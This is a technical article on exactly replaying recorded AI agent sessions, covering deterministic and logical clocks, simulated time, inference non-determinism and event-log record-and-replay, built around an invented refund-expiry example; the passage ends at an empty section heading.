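# Exact replay of AI agent sessions: deterministic clocks, simulation testing and the limits set by model inference

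## What an agent run is and why running it again differs

Exact replay repeats a past session of an AI agent so that the agent's program passes through the same states and takes the same actions as it did the first time. An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, querying a database, sending messages or moving money. What it does at each step depends on the result of the previous one. An agent run, or session, is one execution of the agent, from the request to the outcome.

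An engineer may want to repeat an agent run to explain a failure or test a fix, and an auditor may want to repeat one to learn why a customer did not get a refund. Starting the agent again with the same request seldom helps, because the second run soon diverges from the first. Debuggers that record a program and play it back have long solved this problem for ordinary software. Agents are harder to replay because part of the program is a language model, which can answer the same question differently a minute later.

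### The model, the harness and the tools

The model turns text into more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a callable learned function from a context to an output. The model cannot open a file or issue a refund itself. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" but emits a structured request that other code carries out.

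That other code is the harness, the program around the model. It builds the prompt, sends it, reads the reply, runs the tools, keeps the state and determines when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from the documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The tools are the operations the harness can perform on request, such as running a shell command, searching the web or calling a payment system.

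The three work together in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model service splits the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. These form either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the harness keeps adding to the prompt, whatever happens early in the run stays in the model's input for the rest of it.

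Only the harness is deterministic in the ordinary sense. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as sₖ₊₁ = fₖ(sₖ, xₖ), which means that the same state s and input x give the same next state. A carefully written harness fits this description because, given the same model reply and tool output, it appends the same text and makes the same next call. A model call doesn't fit, since one prompt can yield several replies, and neither does a tool that reads a database other people are writing to.

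A boundary is any point where the harness takes in something it does not determine itself, such as a model reply, a tool result, a clock reading or a random number. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a record-and-replay system for agents, places its boundaries at model calls, tool calls and routing decisions (the choice of which step comes next), because these are the points where a second run can depart from the first. Some boundaries hide a lot of activity. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and several searches can happen there before the harness receives a single reply.

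### A refund that expires

Many agents act under rules. In a governed run, a component called the gateway must apply a stated policy to allow or deny each action with outside effects before it happens, and the decision is stored in the run's record. ionalpha's *Flynn* (2026), an open-source agent runtime, checks every model call and tool call this way against a list of granted capabilities. The OWASP Agent Control Standard, which Mandl and colleagues survey, gives the same job to a "Guardian" that can also modify or escalate an action.

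In this invented example, a shop's support agent is handling a complaint. A supervisor has approved a $40 refund, and the approval expires at 14:30:00. The gateway is ordinary code with a single rule, which allows the refund only if the latest clock reading is before then. The harness calls the gateway twice, once when the model proposes the refund and once just before payment. For simplicity, only the order lookup takes time.

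| Event | What happens | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness reads the clock | 14:29:50 | Clock |
| 2 | The model proposes the refund | Refund $40 | Model |
| 3 | The gateway checks the proposal | Allow | Computed from the policy and events 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The harness looks up the order | The order's details, after 15 seconds | Tool |
| 5 | The harness reads the clock again | 14:30:05 | Clock |
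| 6 | The gateway checks again before payment | Deny | Computed from the policy and events 2 and 5 |
| 7 | The agent reports the denial | A message to the customer | Model |

Five of the seven values come from outside the program. The other two, the gateway decisions, follow from those five by rule and are logged because this is a governed run. No component malfunctioned. If the lookup had taken five seconds, the second clock reading would have been 14:29:55 and the customer would have received the money.

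### Where two runs part

Start with the model. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, and the service normally draws the next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) calls the random sampling of tokens intentional non-determinism. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the service takes the top one, which in theory removes the randomness. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Some providers accept a seed instead, a number that fixes the random draws. Cohere documents that the same seed gives the same tokens, but warns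 that model updates may invalidate this.

Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, because the model's scores for the next token vary slightly between requests. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects how the arithmetic rounds. The next request may also run on different hardware. Anthropic warns in the reference for its Ruby library that even at temperature 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic".

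Small variations of this kind matter a great deal to an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. The runs covered three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten runs of every task in each combination. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, two runs of the same task typically first differed at token 5 with temperature 1.0 and at token 56 with temperature 0.

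In one pair of their runs, both at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. No tool had run by token 94, so the difference must have started in inference, the computation that produces the model's reply.

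Tools can return different results from one run to the next because the world outside the agent changes. The order in the refund example may have shipped since yesterday, and web pages and mailboxes change all the time. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) adds smaller sources of variation, such as the headers that delivery networks attach to web responses and noise from the machine the agent runs on.

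A program also uses values that its author may barely notice, such as the time of day, which decides the outcome in the refund example. AGNT5's *Determinism*, a vendor's guide to writing repeatable workflows, describes a job that loads data by date. If the job runs on Monday and doesn't store the date, a replay later in the week loads different data. Random identifiers also make runs differ. If the harness generates a new ID for each request, the records of two runs differ even when everything else is the same, and if the ID gets into the prompt, the model's input differs too.

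Order can change a run even when every value stays the same. If a harness sends out two lookups at once and appends each result as it arrives, both may return exactly what they returned last time, but the model reads a different prompt if they arrive in a different order. Enterprise Context Management's *The Determinism Problem* proposes letting the work run in parallel and fixing only the sequence in which results enter the agent's state. The harness's own code can also vary the order, so it may not be as deterministic as assumed. AGNT5 lists the iteration order of a Python set as a hazard, and Bolin reports that an early version of Codex failed to list some of its tools in a consistent order. This raised costs, because the provider reuses earlier computation only when the beginning of the prompt matches exactly.

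When a call times out and the harness retries it, the run gains a call, so the third model call in one run may correspond to the fourth in another. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, asks that each retry be recorded separately, because a later success can otherwise hide the earlier failure.

Finally, the model itself may have changed between runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. A harness can call a model by a snapshot identifier, which denotes one fixed version, or by an alias, which points to whatever version the provider currently serves. The alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek announced those in its release notes, so they weren't silent, but a harness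 that called the alias got the new model without any change to its own code or settings. Of nine providers, Abraham and Bucknall found only two that publish a central list of which snapshot each alias stands for.

The provider can change its system prompt, filters and routing even when the model snapshot is fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. The agent's owner can also make a rerun differ by updating the harness, which may change which tools are available or when the loop stops, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out.

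### Three activities called replay

The word "replay" covers at least three activities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of replay is reading a trace, the stored list of what happened, without executing anything. Flynn's /replay command does this when it redraws a recorded run on screen from its events. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), an open-source recorder for agents, calls this read-only mode "forensic". In the refund example, a reader would find the clock reading of 14:30:05 directly above the denial, which may be enough to explain it. But a trace can't show what a corrected program would have done.

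Another is the live re-run, which starts the agent again with a live model and live tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Khatchadourian uses "replay" for repeated execution under stated conditions, and his results show that runs can reach the same decision through different steps. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifty synthetic data-handling cases, three runs each. All three runs recorded the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool that escalates to a human. The refund agent could behave like this too. If run again at 16:00, it would be denied at the first gateway check and might never look up the order, yet the customer would get the same answer.

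Exact replay runs the harness again and supplies every boundary value from the event log, the ordered record of what crossed the boundaries during the original run. When the harness requests the time, it receives 14:29:50. When it requests a model reply, it receives the stored proposal. The gateway's code also runs again, and it reaches "deny" at event 6 because it receives the same time as before, 14:30:05. The replay doesn't call the model or the order database, and it cannot move money. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same approach of re-executing the deterministic glue code and treating the model's output as recorded input. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also gets its determinism from recorded responses, without assuming that a model would repeat them.

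All this depends on the recording being complete. Chawla and Koul's "full replay" makes no model calls, but any outside influence the developer forgot to mark as a boundary still runs live. If the first clock reading in the refund example had not been recorded, the replay would use the current time, and the gateway would deny at event 3 what it had originally allowed.

Product labels don't reliably indicate which activity a tool performs. NovaFabric's "exact" mode executes nothing; it reports whether a run has a pinned software environment and a seed on every call. Its "mocked" mode re-executes the program against recorded replies. Even a perfect exact replay only repeats what the model answered in the past run, and gives no information about what the model would answer next time.

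Engineers have four broad ways to deal with runs that do not repeat. They can record what crosses the boundaries and execute the harness against that record. They can use deterministic simulation testing, which runs the whole system inside a simulator where one seed fixes time, scheduling, randomness and faults. They can change the inference software so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. Or they can accept the variation, run the agent many times and measure how often each outcome occurs.

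## How a deterministic clock works

A program usually gets the time by calling the operating system, and any line of code can make that call. Each such call in a harness is a boundary that developers easily miss because it looks harmless. A deterministic clock gathers these calls in one object. All other code reads the time from that object, so replacing it changes the time for the whole harness.

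Programmers already use this pattern to test ordinary software. Coder's *introducing quartz* presents a clock library for Go in which a "real" clock passes each call to the standard library in production, while a mock clock gives tests precise control over time. Coder says the idea is not new. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.3.0*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, has the same pair of clocks for its security-sensitive components.

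### One source of time

The agent runtime Flynn implements this design in one short package, documented in pkg.go.dev's *clock* (2026). Its Clock interface has a single function, Now, which returns the current time. Production code uses the System clock, which reads the computer's time. Tests and replays use the Manual clock, whose time stays fixed until the program calls Advance to move it forward by a given duration or Set to move it to a given time. The harness code is identical in both cases. Flynn's developers call this choice foundational because deterministic replay is "impossible if wall-clock time leaks in at arbitrary call sites".

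A replay needs the times from the live run, so the recorder stores them in the event log. During the replay, the clock object either returns the stored readings in order or moves to the next stored time before each event. Fluxtion's *How to Use Event Replay*, a guide to a commercial Java tool for event processing, describes the second method. In its demonstration, a program handles two profit-and-loss updates with a real pause of 250 milliseconds between them and prints the times 14:40:58.794 and 14:40:59.075. The replay prints the same two times whenever it runs.

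Fluxtion's log holds one timestamp per event, so in a replay every clock reading made while handling an event returns the same value. That is fine when handling takes a millisecond, but a harness that waits 15 seconds for a tool and then reads the clock again needs another log entry for the second reading.

ionalpha replays stored reference runs in its automatic tests of Flynn, where a change in behaviour shows up as a difference from the stored run. The replay features meant for users were still in progress in version 0.1.2 (July 2026).

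### Timers that fire on command

Harnesses also need to wait before retrying a failed call, or to stop waiting for a slow tool. Flynn has a second interface for this, Timing, which adds timers to the clock. A 30-second timer fires after 30 real seconds on the System clock, but on the Manual clock it fires only when a call to Advance or Set moves the time past its deadline. A test of an hour-long delay therefore finishes almost immediately with the Manual clock.

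A manual clock can introduce its own bug. Suppose a test checks that a queue retries a job after 30 seconds. The queue runs in parallel with the test and needs a moment to set its timer. If the test advances the clock by 30 seconds before the queue has set its timer, the queue sets it for 30 seconds after the new time, and the timer never fires because the test doesn't advance the clock again. Whether the test passes then depends on how busy the machine is, which is the kind of variation the clock was supposed to remove. Flynn's remedy is a function called PendingTimers, which returns the number of timers that are set and have not yet fired. The test waits until the count reaches one before advancing the clock.

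A related race affects code that waits for a fixed deadline. One thread reads the clock, finds the deadline is two seconds away and prepares a timer. Before it can register the timer, another thread moves the clock past the deadline, so the timer misses the advance that should have fired it. The Go package *clocktest* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) prevents this by checking the time and registering the timer under one lock, so other threads can't move the clock in between.

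A timer can use a computer's wall clock, which gives the date and hour, or its monotonic clock, which only measures how much time has passed. Computers correct their wall clocks over the network, which can move the time forward or back. pkg.go.dev's *clock* (2026), a different Go package from Flynn's with the same name, gives the example of a lease, a temporary claim on a piece of work. If a program measures the lease in wall time, a correction can make the lease look expired while its owner is still working.

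lash's *clock.rs*, the time source of a replayable runtime written in Rust, keeps the two apart. Wall-clock timestamps go into durable records and have to come out the same in a replay. Monotonic readings serve only to measure elapsed time, and lash never stores them. This has a consequence for any harness built that way. If it gave up on a tool after 30 seconds, a replay can't recompute that decision from readings nobody kept, so the log has to hold the outcome itself, namely that the call timed out.

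### The refund, run four times

In the refund example, the first clock reading is 14:29:50 and the approval expires at 14:30:00, so the customer gets the money only if the order lookup takes less than 10 seconds. The lookup took 15 seconds in the original run.

| Run | First reading | Order lookup | Second reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 14:29:50 | 15 seconds | 14:30:05 | Denied just before payment |
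| Live re-run, 7 seconds faster | 14:29:50 | 8 seconds | 14:29:58 | Paid |
| Live re-run the next morning | 09:00:00 | Does not happen | None | Denied at the proposal |
| Exact replay | 14:29:50, from the log | From the log | 14:30:05, from the log | Denied just before payment |

For the faster re-run, suppose an engineer sets a test machine's clock back to 14:29:50 and starts the agent with a live model and live tools. The re-run begins at the right time, but the database happens to respond sooner, so the refund goes through. Setting the clock controls when a run starts but not how long each step takes. The next morning's run ends at the first gateway check because the approval has already expired.

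The exact replay may take only a few milliseconds, but the gateway still receives two clock readings 15 seconds apart and denies the payment again.

The engineer can also use a manual clock to try times that never occurred. If the clock starts at 14:29:50 and advances by nine seconds, the gateway allows the payment. If it advances by ten, the gateway denies the payment, because the rule requires a reading before 14:30:00. This is a useful test of the rule, but it no longer repeats the original run.

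### Clocks that only count

Recorded readings reproduce any branch that depends on the hour. They are less reliable for putting events in order when several machines are involved, because each machine has its own clock and the clocks disagree. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* solved this with a logical clock, a counter that orders events without giving the time. Each process keeps a counter C and attaches its value to every message. In the usual form of the update rule,

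- for an event of its own, including sending a message, the process sets C to C + 1;
- on receiving a message that carries the number m, it sets C to max(C, m) + 1.

Suppose the harness and the order service both start their counters at 0. The harness raises its counter to 1 and sends the lookup request with that number attached. The service receives the request and sets its counter to max(0, 1) + 1 = 2. To keep the example to three events, assume it replies in the same step and attaches the 2. The harness receives the reply and sets its counter to max(1, 2) + 1 = 3. The request, the lookup and the reply are now numbered 1, 2 and 3. If the service's wall clock were a minute slow, it would timestamp the lookup at about 14:29, and a log sorted by wall time would put the lookup before the request that caused it.

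Lamport's rule guarantees that if one event could have influenced another, the first has the smaller number. But a smaller number does not prove influence, because an event in some unrelated service may also have the number 1 without having influenced anything in the refund.

Within a single process, a plain counter is enough to order events. Manikandan's *Deep Dive* describes how IntentusNet, a recorder for agent runs, numbers its events with a class called DeterministicClock, which adds one each time. He chose a counter because wall clocks drift between machines, can go backwards after a correction, and leave the order of close events ambiguous. IntentusNet's replay function returns the stored final response without running any agent code, so its counter never has to supply the time to a program. A counter would not be enough for the refund gateway, because knowing that the second check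 is event 6 does not show whether 14:30:00 has passed. Flynn has one package for supplying the time and another for ordering writes.

### Skipping the wait

Simulations use virtual time to avoid hours of waiting. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to advance it. In a discrete-event simulation, the simulator takes the earliest event from a queue, sets the clock to that event's time, runs the event and queues any new events it causes. A simulator can instead advance time in fixed steps and recalculate the system's state after each one. The paper's agents follow explicit beliefs, goals and plans and contain no language model, but simulating them has the same benefit as simulating agents that use one. A developer can repeat a test exactly because the simulator controls time and which agent acts next.

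*ARE*, a 2025 paper from Meta, introduces Agents Research Environments, a platform that brings virtual time to agents built on language models. It simulates apps such as email and a calendar, along with events like a friend's reply arriving one minute in. According to Meta's *Environment API*, the clock ticks in one-second steps by default and jumps to the next event in queue-based mode. When the agent calls a tool that waits, the simulation switches from ticking to jumping, so a scenario that would take hours can finish in minutes. If the refund agent had to wait until the next day for a supervisor, a test could skip straight to the next day. A simulator can also use a seed to decide which of two simultaneous events goes first.

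### Where real time leaks in

All of this fails if any code gets the time from another source. The simplest case is a direct call to the system clock, which Fluxtion lists first among the reasons a replay may not match the original. Automatic checks on the source code can catch many of these calls. ionalpha already uses such checks to stop Flynn's code from opening network connections that bypass its controls, and a similar rule could forbid direct calls to the system clock.

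Timeouts inside libraries are harder to find because they may not appear in the harness's own code. A library for web requests might time out after 30 seconds of real time. It won't do so when a test advances the manual clock by an hour in a few real milliseconds, but it may if an engineer pauses the program in a debugger for a minute, even though the manual clock hasn't moved. lash avoids part of the problem by sending every sleep through its clock, so a test clock can end the sleep without a real wait. This works for a third-party library only if the library accepts an external clock. Otherwise the harness has to treat the timeout as a boundary and record it.

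Time can also enter through the prompt. Many harnesses include today's date in it, and if they read the date from the system clock, a replay the next day builds a request that differs from the recorded one by a character or two. A strict replayer reports this as a divergence. In a live re-run, the model gets a different input and may well answer differently.

Identifiers that get into the prompt cause the same problem, and Enterprise Context Management notes that some also serve as lookup keys. Many sortable IDs begin with the time of creation and end in random characters. A deterministic clock makes only the timestamp reproducible, so the harness must also record the random part or generate it from a seed.

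The harness cannot control the remaining leaks. tianpan.co's *your scheduled agent has four clocks* (2026), a blog post about scheduled agents, counts separate times for the scheduler, the machine that runs the agent, the model and the service behind a tool. The model estimates the current time from any timestamps in its context and an imprecise representation of when its training data ended. The service behind a tool has its own wall clock, which determines when an action takes effect. In the refund example, the gateway could allow a payment at 14:29:59 by the harness's clock and the payment service could process it at 14:30:01 by its own, rejecting it if the service also enforces the expiry. The rejection does no harm in an exact replay, because it is part of the stored reply, but no setting of the harness's clock can prevent it in a live re-run.

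### How long did the model think?

Replaying a session doesn't require knowing how long the model took to answer, because the next recorded clock reading already includes the delay. A simulation has no recorded readings, so while the model generates its reply, the simulator must either stop the clock or advance it by some amount.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the two cases as short loops. In the synchronous loop, the environment waits for the agent's action and then moves to its next state. In the real-time loop, the environment waits for a fixed interval, then applies the agent's action if one is ready and moves on without one if not. With a long enough interval, the two loops behave the same.

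Stopping the clock makes slow models look better than they are. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, first with the game paused during each reply and then with it running. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per reply, while Jev, a small model that picks from a list of permitted actions, takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol won in five of the six game types when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Even a reply in under a second can come too late. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 milliseconds to reply. The model chose a left turn that was safe when it received the state of the board, but the snake had already moved on when the turn took effect.

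Meta's platform instead pauses its simulated clock while the model generates a reply, then moves it forward by the time the generation took. If the clock stopped at 14:29:50 and the generation took six seconds, it resumes at 14:29:56. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) adopted this method to keep the timing realistic despite outages and rate limits at the model providers. Timing affects the results of their benchmark, *Gaia2*, which runs on the platform. An agent might have to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes, and a timed action counts only if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

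They also ran the timed tasks in an "instant" mode, in which thinking takes no simulated time. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 26.7% of tasks in this mode, up from 8.1%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 34.4%, up from 0.0%. Those models date from 2025, but the results for GPT-6.1-sol suggest that the problem persists. A simulated run whose clock stops while the model thinks can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still poorly predict how the agent would behave in real use.

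Moving the clock by the measured generation time makes exact replay harder. The paper on Meta's platform describes the environment as deterministic for a given starting state and seed, but this applies only to the environment. According to Meta's *Source code for are.simulation.scenarios.config*, the default mode for generation time is "measured". The same reply might take four seconds in the morning and nine in the afternoon, so an email due after six seconds would arrive after the reply in the first run and before it in the second. Such a run can be repeated exactly only if the event log also records the durations.

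Counting tokens avoids this. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built games that advance one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on how much time pressure they want. The same output always takes the same amount of simulated time, on any hardware. To see whether tokens are a fair substitute for seconds, they timed DeepSeek's models and fitted a straight line to the results. Each token added 0.0473 seconds, and the line explained 99.86% of the variation. At that rate, 8,000 tokens take a little over six minutes. Wen and colleagues caution against comparing different models this way, since each may split text into tokens differently. A count of the model's tokens also doesn't include the time a tool takes to run.

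The choice of clock also matters in training. Schneider and colleagues, who also count time in tokens, trained copies of one small model on Frogger and Snake. When the games went from the slowest setting to the fastest, the copy trained in an environment that waited for the model lost at least 97% of its reward, while the copy trained by their method, with the clock running, lost 18% on the tasks it was trained on.

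### What stays live

Controlling time removes only one source of variation. With the clock fixed at 14:29:50, a live model may still offer store credit instead of proposing a refund, and the order database may return an order that has since shipped. The two attempts at the Django task would still have diverged at token 94 with identical clock readings. When simulated time depends on tokens, variation in the length of the model's replies also changes the clock, because a longer reply moves the time further forward. To repeat the denial at 14:30:05, an engineer needs the stored model replies and order details as well as the two clock readings.

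## The case for recording a run and replaying the record

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the simplest way to handle this is to store its replies and return them during replay instead of calling the model again. The replay then doesn't depend on whether the model could produce the same replies twice. The documentation of hark, an open-source recorder for agents, calls determinism "a property of the harness, not the model."

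Replaying a recorded run requires almost nothing from the model's provider, who doesn't have to keep the hardware the same, honour a seed or even keep the model in service. The requirements all apply to the program around the model.

### The proof

Mandl and colleagues' formula for a deterministic step, applied to the whole harness, becomes:

s(i+1) = f(s(i), e(i))

Here f is the harness's code, e(i) is the next value to cross a boundary, and s(i) is everything the harness holds after i events, including the prompt so far and its place in the code. The claim is that the same starting state, code and sequence of events give the same state at every step.

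Call the states of the replay s′(i). The proof is a short induction.

- At the start, s′(0) = s(0), because the replay begins with the recorded request and configuration.
- Suppose s′(i) = s(i). The replay feeds in the recorded e(i), so s′(i+1) = f(s′(i), e(i)) = f(s(i), e(i)) = s(i+1).

The states therefore match at every step. The harness's actions, such as the next prompt or tool call, also match because each action depends only on the current state.

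In the refund example, the five values from outside are the events, and the two gateway decisions are part of f. Two of the events are plain text from the model, and the proof does not depend on how the model produced that text.

The induction step fails if the code reads anything that is not in the log, because f is then no longer a function of s and e alone. The proof also fails if two events change places or if someone has edited the code. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a similar theorem for governed agents and explicitly assumes that there are no hidden inputs, so its guarantee does not cover anything non-deterministic that the recorder missed. In practice, exact replay depends on how far engineers can make these premises true.

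### Recording a whole process

Record and replay worked for ordinary programs before language-model agents existed. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger from Mozilla that records unmodified Linux programs, including Firefox. It records at the boundary between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the program requests a file's contents, a network packet or the time, rr stores what the kernel put into the program's memory and registers. During replay, the program executes its own instructions again, but rr skips each request to the kernel and fills in the stored result, so the replay opens none of those files and sends no packets over the network.

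Interruptions are harder to replay because the operating system can stop a program at almost any instruction to deliver a signal or switch to another thread. rr runs one thread at a time, so threads cannot race for the same memory on different processor cores, but it still has to repeat every switch at the same point in the program. Elapsed time can't identify that point because the program's speed varies from run to run. A reliable count of completed instructions would identify it, but O'Callahan and colleagues knew of no x86 processor that provides one. For example, an instruction that triggers a page fault is counted twice.

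Modern Intel processors have one reliable counter, which counts completed conditional branches. Several instructions can share the same branch count, so rr records the count together with the general-purpose registers, including the address of the current instruction. During replay, rr sets an interrupt for slightly before the target point, because these interrupts often arrive dozens of instructions late. It then advances from breakpoint to breakpoint until the count and the registers both match the recording.

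On four of five test workloads, recording took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long as a normal run, and replay took 0.72 to 1.56 times as long. Replay can be faster than the original run because the kernel does less work. The fifth workload, a software build that normally uses several cores and starts 2,430 processes, took 7.85 times as long to record and 11.93 times as long to replay.

rr could in principle record a harness too, since a model reply reaches the program as bytes from the network. But it reproduces memory and registers exactly, so it can replay only the program it recorded. An engineer who wants to change a line of the harness and try again needs a log of larger events, one that says "the model proposed a refund" and not "the kernel wrote these bytes at this address".

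### Rebuilding state from events

Business software has long used such logs. *Event Sourcing* (2005) describes applications that store every change as an event and compute their current state by processing the events in order. In its example, the ship King Roy leaves San Francisco and arrives in Hong Kong. An ordinary database would hold only the ship's current position. The event log records the departure and the arrival, so a program can discard the position and rebuild it from the log.

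External systems complicate the rebuild in two ways, for agents as well as other programs. Replay must not send them the same messages again, so a wrapper around each system blocks outgoing messages during replay. Their answers may also have changed since the original run, so the wrapper has to record what it received. For example, a program that looked up an exchange rate on 5 December needs that same rate when it replays the event on 20 December. Model replies have to be recorded for the same reason.

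Temporal, a platform for long-running processes, uses an event history to recover from crashes, a technique called durable execution. The developer writes the main logic as a workflow, which must be deterministic, and puts database queries, model calls and other outside work into separate functions called activities. When the workflow needs an activity, it issues a command, and Temporal arranges the work and stores the result.

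Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The workflow gets the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. If the machine crashes halfway through, another machine runs the workflow again from its first line with the original input. When the code reaches the distance activity, Temporal finds the matching event in the history and returns the stored result without running the activity again. Once the code passes the end of the history, it continues live.

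The same guide gives an example of how one unrecorded value can break a replay. A reporting workflow waits four hours if a random number is at least 50. In the first run the number is 84, so the history contains a timer. In the replay it is 14, so the workflow skips the timer and requests the report. That request doesn't match the next event in the history, and Temporal reports a non-determinism error. Generating the number with Temporal's own library prevents this, because the library stores the number in the history.

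### Matching a request to its answer

An agent recorder works the same way, with model replies in the log. It first has to intercept the harness's external calls, either by wrapping the functions that call the model, the tools and the clock, or by running as a network proxy between the harness and the services it uses.

It then has to store each result before the harness acts on it. Otherwise, if the model proposes a refund, the harness pays it, and the machine loses power before the proposal reaches the disk, the money is gone and the log doesn't show why. agentrr, an early-stage Python debugger modelled on rr, forces every event onto the disk before the agent can use it, so a crash can cut the log short but can't leave a gap in the middle. Stately's *The event log*, which documents a runtime for agents built as state machines, describes a less strict rule. The runtime writes events in batches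 but doesn't start a model call until every earlier entry is safely stored.

During replay, the recorder must find the stored answer to each request. agentrr matches them by position, so the fifth request gets the fifth answer, and it also checks that the request agrees with the recorded one. Other tools compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the request's content, and look up the answer stored under it. In *The Log is the Agent*, the hash of a model request covers the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the guide to an agent orchestrator, adds the temperature and the maximum reply length, so a reply recorded at temperature 0.7 isn't used for a request made at 0.0.

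Lookup by content can return the wrong reply when a program makes the same request twice. The refund harness reads the clock at events 1 and 5 with identical requests. A plain lookup would return 14:29:50 both times, so the gateway would allow a payment that the original run denied. The error would surface only when the harness tried to pay and the log had no response from the payment service. Bernstein avoids this for model calls by keeping a queue of recorded replies for each hash. It returns them in order and treats any request beyond the last recorded reply as a mismatch.

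*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) includes a step's history in its fingerprint, which depends on the step's input, kind, attempt number and the fingerprint of the step before it. The same order lookup made after two different conversations has two different fingerprints. In the paper's tests, a cache that matched calls only by their arguments made 930 unsafe matches, each returning a result from another history, while Pollard's mode for reusing results made none. However, Pollard can reuse fewer results. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gets similar protection by checking a call's position and content together.

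A recorder has to ignore differences between requests that don't matter. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) gives the example of the random ID that OpenAI attaches to each tool call, which Docker's tool replaces with a standard value before it compares requests. Deciding how much to ignore takes judgement. Dropping a random ID is harmless, but a rule that ignored every number would treat a $40 refund and a $400 refund as the same request.

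### When nothing matches

Eventually a replay makes a request with no matching response in the log, because the code has changed or an unrecorded input has changed the run's sequence of steps. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of responses is then not enough, and that the replay needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

When a run makes a call that isn't in the record, a strict replay stops, while a permissive one calls the live model or tool and carries on. Bernstein is strict by default and lets the operator switch on live calls, each with a warning. Pollard has a separate mode for each behaviour, and its strict mode made no outside calls in 155 observations. Permissive replay is useful for extending an old run without paying for its beginning again, but the run is new from the first live answer onwards. Its remaining tool calls may also have real effects, such as moving money.

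ActiveGraph, the agent runtime that Yohei Nakajima describes in *The Log is the Agent*, takes the distinction further. Its agents consist of small pieces of code called behaviours, which react to events and emit new ones. Behaviours must obey a determinism contract, though nothing enforces it while the agent runs. They may not directly read the system clock, draw random numbers or create fresh identifiers. They also may not contact the outside world except through the framework, or depend on global state that changes between calls.

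Suppose a behaviour breaks determinism by writing the current time into an event. Permissive replay emits the stored events again, so the old time reappears and the run loads without an error. Strict replay executes the behaviour again and compares each event it emits with the stored one. Because the new time differs from the old, the replay stops and identifies that event.

Strict replay catches a hidden input only if the input changes an event, so Nakajima slightly overstates the case in calling a successful replay "a proof that the run is reproducible". Suppose the refund gateway read the system clock directly, and the original run began at 15:00. The gateway would deny the refund then and in every later replay, so the test would pass even though the code broke the contract. Stately gives a similar warning about its own checks, which compare a hash of the state after each entry and therefore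 miss an altered event that leads to the same state.

ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration that researches three companies for an investor. A run produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Nakajima ran it twice and got byte-identical logs. In both runs, every model and tool reply came from fixtures, which are stored answers shipped with the software. The test shows that a fairly elaborate program turned the same 151 answers into the same 671 events, as expected from the induction. It didn't cover recording a live run, and none of its tools changed anything outside the program.

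### Recording on the network

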